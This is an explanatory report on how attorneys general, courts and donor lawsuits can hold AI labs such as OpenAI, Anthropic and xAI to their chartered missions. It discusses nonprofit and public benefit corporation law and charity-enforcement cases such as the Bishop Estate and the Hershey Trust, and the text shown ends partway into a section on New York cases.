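# Attorneys general, courts and donor lawsuits as enforcers of AI lab missions

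## What do AI labs legally owe to their missions?

Some companies that build the most advanced AI systems have a legal duty to pursue a public mission as well as, or ahead of, profit. The mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a charter that commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first made a broader promise of this kind but later dropped it.

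A purpose written into an organisation's charter can bind its directors. By contrast, Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). How tightly a charter binds directors depends on the organisation's legal form and on whether anyone outside the boardroom has the right to complain and is willing to use it.

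### Four legal forms

An American corporation is chartered in one state, and that state's law generally governs what its directors owe and to whom, even if its offices are elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco but chartered in Delaware.

In an ordinary company, the corporation owns the assets, stockholders own the corporation, and the stockholders elect directors to run it. Because the directors manage the company on behalf of others, they have fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before making decisions, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. In practice, loyalty to an ordinary company means loyalty to the stockholders' financial interest, especially when somebody wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's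 purchase of Twitter. In his view, the offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that they would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public square. Stockholders who think that directors have failed them can vote against them, sell their shares or sue.

A nonprofit corporation can pay salaries, sell things and build up wealth, but it has no stockholders to whom it could pay out the surplus. Under OpenAI's founding certificate, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the corporation has no stock and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable and educational purposes. None of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If it winds up, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to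 a government for a public purpose. A nonprofit's directors have the same duties of care and loyalty as other directors, but they have no stockholders to owe them to. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, known here as the California memorandum, records that the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to its "public beneficiaries".

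In a charitable trust, an older device, someone gives property to a trustee, who holds the legal title but may use the property only for a stated charitable purpose. The trustee can be a corporation but need not be, and lawyers disagree about when donations to a nonprofit corporation are held in such a trust. The answer can matter a great deal because a trust attaches to the property itself. Directors may be able to amend their corporation's purposes by a vote, but under the trust theory that vote would not free money donated for the old purposes. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's assets, arguing among other things that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI called the trust "purported" and replied that the claim had no basis in fact or law.

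A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with stockholders, but Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Under this balancing duty, directors can favour public goals even when that hurts sales or profits, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* explains.

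The duty to balance leaves directors mostly free, because it does not fix how much weight each interest gets. Directors who think hard about the public benefit and then choose the profitable course have still met it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's arrangements leave the company wide leeway in how to measure whether it benefits society. Users, neighbours and the general public may be among the people whom directors must consider, but they get no legal claim of their own. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, made this point about OpenAI's first plan, under which a public benefit corporation would have run the business free of the charity's control. The campaign said that if the corporation had grossly disregarded the mission, only its shareholders would have had recourse.

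California officials also use "public benefit corporation" for a kind of charity, including in the opening lines of the California memorandum. From here on, the term always means a for-profit corporation.

### Why a charity needs an outside enforcer

Stockholders watch directors because their own money is at stake. A charity has nobody in that position, and OpenAI's founding documents left the directors answerable to one another. The 2015 certificate provided for no members, and the bylaws then made the directors the members. As members, they elected the board, could remove directors with or without cause, and alone could amend the bylaws, so nobody outside the board had a vote. Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, were both directors when the charity registered in California in 2017.

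Directors can discipline managers, and in November 2023 OpenAI's directors tried to do so by removing Altman as chief executive and as a director. Nearly all of the employees backed Altman, who returned to both posts, and within months the board had added five new independent directors. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit came out "stronger than ever". A less flattering reading is that the board had no constituency of its own to turn to when the staff sided with Altman.

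The people whom the charity is meant to serve cannot easily sue either. They must first show standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, before a court will consider whether the claim is a good one. Unlike a stockholder whose shares have lost value, a member of humanity has only an interest shared with some eight billion others. If that were enough, any of them could sue over any decision of OpenAI's board. Courts therefore generally turn away people who sue simply as members of the public, though charity law has exceptions.

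In American states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represents the public in enforcing the purposes of charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit organisations under state law, and in OpenAI's case those beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Only Delaware residents can vote for the attorney general, so most of those beneficiaries have no say in who represents them.

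California's attorney general can also claim authority over OpenAI, because OpenAI works and holds charitable assets there. The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. It covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. Routine supervision starts with the charities' own filings. They must register within thirty days of first receiving assets and then file financial reports every year. OpenAI's registration form gives 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets and has a registry stamp dated 28 August 2017.

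These powers apply to charities. The two attorneys general are the primary regulators of nonprofits but have no matching role over public benefit corporations, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. Their authority over an AI business therefore depends on how much of it a charity controls, which has changed twice at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began purely as a charity. When it applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its assets then included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The purpose clause of its 2015 certificate of incorporation was looser than the mission people now quote. It covered funding for the research,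 development and distribution of AI technology, which the corporation would seek to open-source "when applicable", and did not mention AGI. The familiar wording came into the charter later, and opponents of the restructuring quoted it against the company in 2025 in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

The second step came in 2019, when the board created a for-profit arm, OpenAI, L.P., that could take investors' money. By OpenAI's account, the founders had expected donations to cover the cost of the research, but computing power proved too expensive. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The new entity capped the returns of investors and employees, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the entity in exchange for a capped stake, at a price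 based on an independent valuation. OpenAI warned investors that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one.

The legally important feature of this capped-profit arm was the charity board's control over it, which Not For Private Gain describes as control at the level of management. Directors who owed their duties to the mission were also in charge of the business, so an attorney general supervising the charity had a way to reach the company's commercial decisions. OpenAI had also reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern.

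In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, during talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, the recapitalization, which turned the for-profit arm from a limited liability company into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and remained in control, as board chair Taylor (2025) announced that day in *Built to benefit everyone*.

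The Foundation controls OpenAI Group but no longer holds most of its economic value. At closing it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The profit caps are gone. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, the Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. The other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though Not For Private Gain notes that they may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

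The two boards are also mostly the same people. Under the plan at closing, every Foundation director would sit on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; a second director was to leave the Group's board within a year. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But it means the same person can owe loyalty to the mission as a Foundation director and have to weigh the mission against stockholders' returns as a Group director. The exception is safety and security decisions, in which the states' conditions allow OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain warned that if the shared directors become loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the Group's directors will mean very little. That seems logically right, because a power to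 remove directors is most effective when the people who hold it are not the ones they might remove.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI compared

No charity controls Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has tried to get a similar effect inside a for-profit company through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, hold a special class of stock that carries no economic rights but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trust as a way to help the company balance its goals responsibly, so the directors the trustees choose still have the ordinary balancing duty of a Delaware public benefit corporation.

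Musk formed xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with the stated aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI ended its benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI's parent in February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

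| Organisation | Legal form | State of incorporation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit corporation, tax-exempt as a charity | Delaware |
| OpenAI Group | Public benefit corporation under the Foundation's control | Delaware |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware |
| xAI | For-profit company without benefit status since May 2024; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Nevada at its formation (SpaceX is a Texas corporation) |

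Attorneys general, donors, stockholders and federal agencies might each hold these companies to a mission. Attorneys general have authority over charities, which gives them a basis for acting against OpenAI that they lack with Anthropic and xAI. Among donors, Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has gone to court over what became of it. Stockholders are the obvious people to bring a complaint against a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic has had public stockholders since November 2026, when it raised $81.3 billion in a record share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Federal agencies also have relevant powers. The Internal Revenue Service recognised OpenAI as a tax-exempt charity in November 2016, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, received the prospectuses in which Anthropic and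 SpaceX described themselves to investors.

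## Who may sue when a charity strays from its purpose?

Centuries ago, English law faced the problem of charities whose beneficiaries could not easily sue. According to The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, the Crown's lawyers already defended subjects who could not defend themselves, and they came to defend charities too. American states later gave the same role to their attorneys general.

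A charity's money does not belong to the state, and the charity-law scholar Evelyn Brody points out that a charity serves the people its founders, funders and board have chosen, who are often not the general public. An attorney general is therefore supposed to enforce the purpose stated in the charity's own papers, even if another use of the money would do voters more good.

### What California's attorney general can do

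California statutes set out many of the attorney general's powers. The main statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, under which OpenAI registered in 2017. *Government Code section 12598*, which is part of the act, recognises that the attorney general also has broad common-law powers.

Section 12588 lets the attorney general's office investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, order people to testify under oath and demand records. These orders work like subpoenas, so the office can read internal documents before deciding whether to sue. Private plaintiffs usually have to file a lawsuit before they can demand such documents.

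Under California's Corporations Code, a charity must give the attorney general twenty days' notice before disposing of all or substantially all of its assets outside the ordinary course of its activities. The notice gives the attorney general time to object or sue but does not stop the deal by itself. Nonprofit hospitals, by contrast, need the attorney general's consent to a sale. The groups that petitioned over OpenAI in 2025 cited the hospital conversions of the 1990s as a precedent, and OpenAI replied that the statutes behind those cases did not apply to it. OpenAI gave notice of its recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025, according to the California Attorney General, about two weeks before OpenAI and the attorney general signed their agreement.

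If negotiation fails, the attorney general can go to court under Government Code section 12591. That section also bars courts from changing or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party, so a charity cannot escape its trust by settling with a friendly plaintiff. *Lynch v. Spilman* (Sullivan, 1967) involved a typical suit by the state. A nonprofit called Medicine Lodge had dissolved and distributed its land to its own members, and the attorney general asked the court to put the land under a charitable trust. OpenAI argues that the case does not apply to it because Medicine Lodge's members allegedly paid nothing, whereas OpenAI's charity received a stake in the for-profit arm in return for the assets it moved there in 2019.

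Recovering property is the serious remedy, because the fines are tiny for an organisation of OpenAI's size. *California § 12591.1* caps the civil penalty at $10,000 for a violation intended to deceive or defraud, though it also provides for cease-and-desist orders.

Under *Government Code section 12596*, California's attorney general can sue within ten years after a claim accrues, which broadly means after the state first has grounds to sue. An analysis for the California Legislature (2015) described a bill to extend this limit to more kinds of claim by the attorney general, and the section now covers them. If OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets gave rise to a claim, the state could bring it until 2029. The ten-year limit applies only to the attorney general's suits, and private plaintiffs usually have much less time.

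### Delaware's attorney general and the Court of Chancery

Delaware's attorney general works with fewer written rules, drawing authority mainly from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The Delaware Courts (2026) cited the state supreme court's 1991 decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* for the attorney general's duty to protect the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. This supervision can extend to small details. In the case before the court, a petitioner asked to be confirmed as sole director of the Stephen A. Marks Foundation from a date about six months before the meeting that supposedly elected her. The attorney general accepted the election but objected to the date.

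Delaware statutes also let the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. When a nonprofit healthcare organisation converts, the attorney general first determines how much of its value the public is owed, subject to the court's approval. Delaware has no equivalent procedure for AI labs. It also seems to have no general rule requiring charities to report large asset sales. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists that requirement as "not defined in the state". So the attorney general may first learn of a deal from the newspapers, a complaint or a court filing.

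The Court of Chancery is Delaware's specialist court for corporate and trust disputes. Its judges sit without a jury and can order people to do something or to stop, which is usually more useful against a straying charity than damages. Delaware's judges also expect the attorney general to take part in such cases. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), a corporation that administered a charitable trust wanted to sell some of the trust's land, and only the corporation and the buyers were in court. The Delaware Supreme Court paused the case so that the attorney general could be heard.

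### Which state's law applies?

Delaware law governs the duties that directors of OpenAI's charity owe it, even though they run it from California. This is because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation applies to relations inside a corporation. Without this rule, a director could face a different standard of loyalty in every state where the corporation had an office.

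The doctrine determines which law applies, but not who may sue or in which court. A California judge can hear a case against the directors of a Delaware charity and apply Delaware's fiduciary duties to them. Under the California memorandum, Delaware law likewise governs the directors' duties, but disputes under the agreement go to the superior court in San Francisco. California law still covers matters outside a charity's internal governance, such as registration, fundraising from Californians and the protection of charitable property in the state.

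Roughly, Delaware law governs directors' conduct, and California has an independent claim to protect the assets. This division is hard to apply when a board decision moves assets, and those are the decisions people dispute. OpenAI's 2019 transfer could be described as an internal decision of a Delaware board or as a disposal of charitable property in California. The 2025 petitioners argued that the internal affairs doctrine did not apply. OpenAI declined to debate the point, saying it was not "profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general.

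An attorney general can also gain authority over an out-of-state charity by agreement. The Nemours Foundation is based in Florida, but under a decades-old settlement it is supposed to spend half its money in Delaware. A Florida appeals court held that Delaware's attorney general could sue over the foundation's administration, according to Legal Newsline's *Del. AG can sue DuPont trust to get half its money spent*.

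### Directors and officers

Among private plaintiffs, people inside the charity have the strongest position. In 1961 the board of a California college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasizes manipulating muscles and joints, began turning it into a conventional medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had reviewed the plan, concluded that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest", and declined to support the suit, which the trial judge dismissed.

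In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) wrote for the majority of California's supreme court that the three trustees could sue, because trustees are few, already have a duty to manage the charity, and are the most likely to notice a breach. Traynor also thought the attorney general had applied the wrong test. The college could use its assets only for the purposes for which it had received them, even if the new use served the public. This is probably the most useful point in the case for anyone who wants to hold an AI lab to its mission, because a lab can nearly always argue that its new course is good for the public too.

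The other trustees pointed to the college's articles, which allowed it to teach every branch of learning that might "in the future pertain" to health. Traynor answered that, if the allegations were true, the college's purpose was still to run an osteopathic college, and it could teach conventional medicine only as far as this helped to train osteopaths. A trial would have to decide whether the plan went further. OpenAI's 2015 certificate is also loosely worded, so a case about its original purpose could likewise depend on evidence of what the founders told donors and what the charity did in its early years. Justice McComb dissented in *Holt*, arguing that the legislature had given the power to bring such suits to the attorney general alone and that the court should not overturn a ten-year-old precedent that people might have relied on.

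California's legislature later sided with the majority. Section 5142 of the Corporations Code, which it passed in 1978, says who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer or a director
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets
- the attorney general, or a relator whom the attorney general has approved.

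The list leaves out the general public and does not mention donors as such. The legislature wrote it for charities incorporated in California, so a court would first have to decide which state's law applies to a Delaware charity like OpenAI.

In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) held that a plaintiff who sues as a charity's director must hold that position when the suit begins but not afterwards. Debra Turner had sued her four fellow directors at the Conrad Prebys Foundation in May 2017 over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. That November the four re-elected one another but not her, and two lower courts then ended her case because she was no longer a director. Guerrero revived it, reasoning that directors accused of wrongdoing could otherwise end a case by removing the person who brought it.

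Turner sued before she lost her seat. The ruling does not help a former director who sues only after leaving the board, however much they know. At a charity whose directors mostly agree, the right to sue may never be used, because at least one of them must be willing to take the others to court.

### Relators

An outsider, called a relator, can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name. The relator normally pays for the case while the attorney general keeps control of it, which can help an office with a small budget pursue more cases. But the attorney general can refuse, and California had denied Musk relator status by mid-April 2025, according to OpenAI. The three trustees in *Holt* did not have relator status either. The route is useful when an attorney general agrees with a complaint but lacks the staff to pursue it, and much less so when the outsider thinks the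 attorney general has made the wrong decision.

### People with a special interest

Courts also hear suits from people whose stake in a charity is clearly different from everybody else's. The standard American formula comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, which the Connecticut Supreme Court quoted in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The formula allows suits by the attorney general, a co-trustee, or a person with a "special interest" in enforcement. It excludes people with no such interest and the person who set up the trust.

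Beneficiaries can qualify to sue, but it is difficult. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), Ellerin described an earlier New York case, *Alco Gravure*, in which a foundation's plans would have eliminated a group of beneficiaries' first claim on its money. New York's highest court let the group object because it was small and sharply defined and its members had something concrete to lose.

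OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, which is about as far from a small and sharply defined group as possible. A mission this broad gives almost nobody a special interest, though a charity's written promise to a named group might be enough to create one.

### Donors

Under the traditional rule, a donor who completes a gift gives up ownership of the property, and only the attorney general can enforce the gift's terms unless the donor expressly kept a right to do so.

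The Connecticut Supreme Court applied this rule in *Herzog*. A foundation had given the University of Bridgeport $250,000, in two payments in 1987 and 1988, for scholarships in medical-related education. The university spent the money on nursing students, then closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation alleged that the university had mixed the grants with its general funds and spent them on other things. The foundation had letters setting out the restrictions and accepting the grant, but no clause that returned or redirected the money if the university broke the terms. The court held that the foundation could not sue.

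The foundation relied on a statute that let a university drop a restriction with the donor's written consent. It argued that requiring consent would be pointless if the university could ignore the donor anyway. The majority answered by quoting the drafters' commentary, under which the donor "has no right to enforce the restriction". The drafters' reasons were partly about tax. Donors can deduct only money they have permanently given up, and the drafters did not want them to lose the deduction by keeping too much control. A dissenting opinion complained that the decision let a university double-cross a donor with impunity unless an elected attorney general stepped in.

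New York sided with the donor four years later. R. Brinkley Smithers had promised a hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment centre, but stopped paying about halfway because he thought the hospital was not keeping its promises. He completed the gift in 1983 under written restrictions that the hospital's president countersigned. In 1995, a year after his death, the hospital announced that it would sell the centre's building and move the patients into a hospital ward. His widow demanded to see the accounts. The hospital then disclosed that it had been moving money out of the centre's endowment, and it returned nearly $5 million after the attorney general intervened.

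In 1998 the attorney general made a deal that let the hospital sell the building and pay only $1 million of the proceeds back into the gift fund. Mrs Smithers sued on behalf of the estate. While her appeal was pending, the attorney general reached a second deal that directed all the net proceeds to the gift's purposes. Ellerin, writing for the appeal court's majority, held that the estate could sue alongside the attorney general, noting that the state had learned of several breaches only through the widow. The case settled in 2003, and the hospital paid nearly $6 million to another nonprofit that would oversee a freestanding centre (*N.Y. Hospital Settles Case Filed by Donor's Widow*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2003).

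The two courts disagree, and the differences between the cases don't reconcile their decisions. Smithers had a signed agreement and had kept a right to approve plans and staff, but the Herzog foundation had an exchange of letters, and Ellerin explicitly denied that a donor needs a reserved right. Ellerin presented the ruling as established New York law, though a New York probate judge, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, wrote that it "makes new law".

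California's leading case depended on the form of the gift. In 2000 a foundation gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Under the agreement, the money would go to the university's San Francisco campus if UCLA broke the terms. The foundation sued in 2003, alleging, among other things, that UCLA had appointed someone unqualified. UCLA argued that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce.

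Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, distinguished a trust, whose recipient has a continuing duty to use the property for the purpose, from a conditional gift, whose recipient owns the property outright but loses it if the condition fails. When the wording is unclear, courts usually prefer to find a trust, because forfeiture is harsh and most donors would rather have the work done than the money moved. Here the agreement named a specific replacement recipient, so the court treated it as a contract with a condition, and the donor could sue on it. The case was at an early stage, so the court had to read ambiguities in the donor's favour, and Vogel left open that later evidence might point to a trust.

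Vogel added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had been a trust. That point is less secure because the court did not need it to decide the case, an earlier California decision had reached the opposite conclusion, and section 5142 lists people with a contractual interest but not donors in general. *A Charitable Catch-22* says only that California donors may now have the power to enforce charitable trusts.

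Delaware law looks closer to Connecticut's. The state's attorney general and the administrator of Howard Hughes's estate jointly sued to settle who should control Hughes's medical institute. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the estate from the case. The Connecticut court quoted *Wier* for the rule that the attorney general has "the exclusive power" to enforce charitable trusts.

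### Should courts let private plaintiffs in?

The main argument against private suits is that anyone who dislikes a charity's decisions could harass it with litigation and make it spend donated money on lawyers. In *Herzog*, associations of colleges and schools warned of a flood of "time-consuming, fact-sensitive litigation" over the endless variety of gift restrictions, and the majority agreed. Private suits can also conflict with the state's. The hospital in *Smithers* made a deal with the attorney general and then had to defend that deal against the widow. Plaintiffs may also have their own motives. OpenAI accused Musk, who runs a competitor, of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation".

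The argument for letting others sue is that public enforcers are too few and know too little. When *Turner* reached California's supreme court, the state had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, and the attorney general told the justices that the office could not "work alone". In *Smithers*, the hospital closed its detoxification unit without telling the attorney general, who found out months later from court papers filed by the donor's widow.

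The case for letting insiders sue seems much stronger than the case for letting donors sue. Directors are few and already have a legal duty to the charity. Conflicting suits are also manageable if the attorney general must be a party, as Traynor required, because one judge can then hear both sides. For donors, Ellerin argued that someone with nothing to gain would sue only out of a genuine interest in the gift. That is plausible for a widow protecting a treatment centre, but the argument doesn't cover a donor who has since become the charity's rival.

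### A $1 million gift in three forms

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a charity whose charter commits it to "AI research for the public good". The donor wants the money to pay for research that anyone can read. Two years later, with $600,000 of the gift left, the board stops publishing and starts building commercial products.

A donor who gave money without conditions has no terms to enforce. The attorney general or a director could still sue to enforce the charter, but they would have to show that the charity's products fall outside "AI research for the public good". A competent board will have recorded in its minutes why the products fit that purpose.

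Now suppose the donor's letter said that the charity would hold the money in trust, solely for published research, and the charity accepted. The remaining $600,000 stays tied to published research even if the board rewrites the charter. The attorney general can sue to protect it and to recover anything the charity has spent on products. The donor can sue in New York and probably in California, but not in Connecticut and, after *Wier*, probably not in Delaware. A successful suit returns the money to published research, not to the donor. If such research had become impossible, a judge could redirect the money to the most similar purpose.

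Finally, suppose both sides signed an agreement that any unspent money goes to a named university if the charity stops publishing. The donor can sue on that clause in New York and California, and even Connecticut's rule makes an exception for donors who reserve a right to redirect a gift. The wording has to be explicit, because a court may read the words "on condition that" alone as creating a trust. The university would get the unspent $600,000. But under the classic rule for conditional gifts, the charity would not have to start publishing again, and it could keep building products with money from other sources.

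## How well have state attorneys general policed large charities?

Cases against large charities seldom reach a judge, so most of the evidence about how well attorneys general use their powers comes from a few famous cases. These cases differ widely in what the charities' leaders had done, what the state sought, how much of it the state got and how long that took.

### Hawaii's Bishop Estate

The Bishop Estate, which held the land that Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop left in trust for the Kamehameha Schools, was Hawaii's wealthiest charity by the 1990s. State supreme court justices chose the estate's five trustees. In August 1997 a group of prominent residents, including a federal judge, published an essay called "Broken Trust" that attacked how the trustees ran the estate. The governor ordered an inquiry on 12 August. Seventeen days later Attorney General Margery Bronster reported "credible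 allegations" that the trustees were not carrying out the founder's wishes, in a letter reproduced in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Bronster releases preliminary report* (1997).

Bronster took another year to ask the probate court to remove three of the five trustees. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1998), the petition alleged that Henry Peters and Richard Wong had taken kickbacks from a land deal involving Wong's brother-in-law. It also alleged that Lokelani Lindsey had mismanaged the schools and used trust employees to run errands and help renovate her house. Lindsey denied wrongdoing and blamed a smear campaign by a fellow trustee. A grand jury indicted Peters, whose lawyer said Peters had done "nothing criminally wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hawaiian Trust Hit by Wave of Legal Woes*. Judges later dismissed the criminal charges.

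The trustees' resistance caused part of the delay. *Misplaced Trust*, an essay in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, accused them of wasting the charity's money on expensive lawyers to fight the state's subpoenas. Most suits against a charity's leaders have this problem, because the leaders can usually defend themselves with the money the state is trying to protect.

All five trustees were out by the end of May 1999, about 21 months after the inquiry began, but not through the attorney general's efforts alone. Two trustees, Oswald Stender and Gerard Jervis, had sued fellow trustee Lindsey in December 1997, and a judge removed her after a five-month trial, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999). The court then temporarily removed Peters, Wong and Jervis, and Stender resigned. By then the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been investigating the estate for more than three years, and the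 court was trying to save the estate's tax exemption. The estate kept the exemption and paid the IRS $9 million. The state's own money claims against the former trustees took longer, with a settlement proposed more than three years after the inquiry began (Greene, 2000, *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii*).

Bronster lost her job as attorney general before the trustees lost theirs. Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general with the state Senate's approval, and on 28 April 1999 the Senate voted 14–11 against giving Bronster another term. The vote "infuriated the public", according to *Bronster aftermath* (Chang, 1999).

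Opinions differ on how much the estate changed. In *Renewed Trust*, Brandt, King and colleagues (1999) described major changes in its governance, but they had also written the original essay, so they had some reason to think it had worked. A later, more critical book argued that the interim trustees "handed the keys to the old guard", according to excerpts in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006).

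### Pennsylvania's Hershey Trust

The Hershey case was about a business decision. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune in trust for a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 the trust had more than half its money in Hershey Foods and held 77% of the votes there. That July the trustees announced that they might sell the trust's stake, which would spread the school's money across safer investments. Brody's *Whose Public?* recounts that in December 2001 an official in the attorney general's own office had suggested diversifying.

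People in Hershey were furious. Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court on 12 August to stop any sale that a judge had not approved. Fisher conceded in his petition that a sale would probably increase the trust's value, but argued that the region could lose jobs and tax revenue. A judge granted a preliminary injunction on 4 September. On 17 September, five weeks after Fisher went to court, the trustees voted 10–7 to abandon the sale, turning down $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing-gum company.

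The trustees gave other reasons for stopping the sale. They said Wrigley's offer was partly in stock, which would not have diversified the trust enough, and a rival bid from Nestlé and Cadbury was too low. They said the lawsuit was only "in the back of people's minds", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*. The lawsuit probably had more influence than that. By November, Pennsylvania had a new law that made such sales harder, and ten trustees had resigned, including all seven who had voted for the Wrigley bid.

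Whether this was good enforcement is open to question, because the trust existed for the children at the school and Fisher was mostly defending the town. Under the test in *Holt*, the California case about the osteopathic college, the town's jobs were irrelevant. The Pennsylvania judge took a broader view, writing that property given to a charity is "in a measure public property". Judge Pellegrini, dissenting on appeal, countered that nothing in the state's trust code let an attorney general act as a co-trustee.

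In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated the cost of blocking the sale with an event study, which compares a share price's reaction to news with the movement expected from the rest of the market. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when the trustees announced the possible sale, and fell to $65 after they abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the trust. These figures depend on investors having judged the company's prospects correctly. They also leave out whatever the town gained by keeping its factories, though the town was not the trust's beneficiary. If the estimate is even roughly right, the attorney general cost the children he was supposed to protect hundreds of millions of dollars.

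The state's later dealings with the trust were more conventional. In 2003 the trust agreed to restrict business with companies connected to its board members. In 2011 former board member Robert Reese accused the trust of financial irregularities, then withdrew the charges. The attorney general's office continued its investigation, which also covered the purchase of a golf course with school money. In 2013 the office reached a settlement that limited trustees' pay and the number of posts they could hold at affiliated companies but imposed no penalties, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*. The Hershey Trust Company announced that the attorney general had found "no wrongdoing" by the board.

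By May 2016 the state was asking the trust to cut pay in line with the 2013 agreement and asking three trustees to resign, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016). A new settlement that July capped trustees' pay at $110,000 and their terms at ten years, and three trustees agreed to leave by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). The state got most of what it asked for in about three months, but it was still trying to cut the board's pay three years after the trustees had signed an agreement on it.

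### New York's Trump Foundation and National Rifle Association

In June 2018, New York Attorney General Barbara Underwood sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation, a small charity that Trump had led, along with Trump and three of his children. She accused them of using the foundation's money to settle disputes for Trump's businesses and to help his 2016 campaign. She sought to dissolve the foundation, recover $2.8 million in restitution, and limit the family's future roles in charities.

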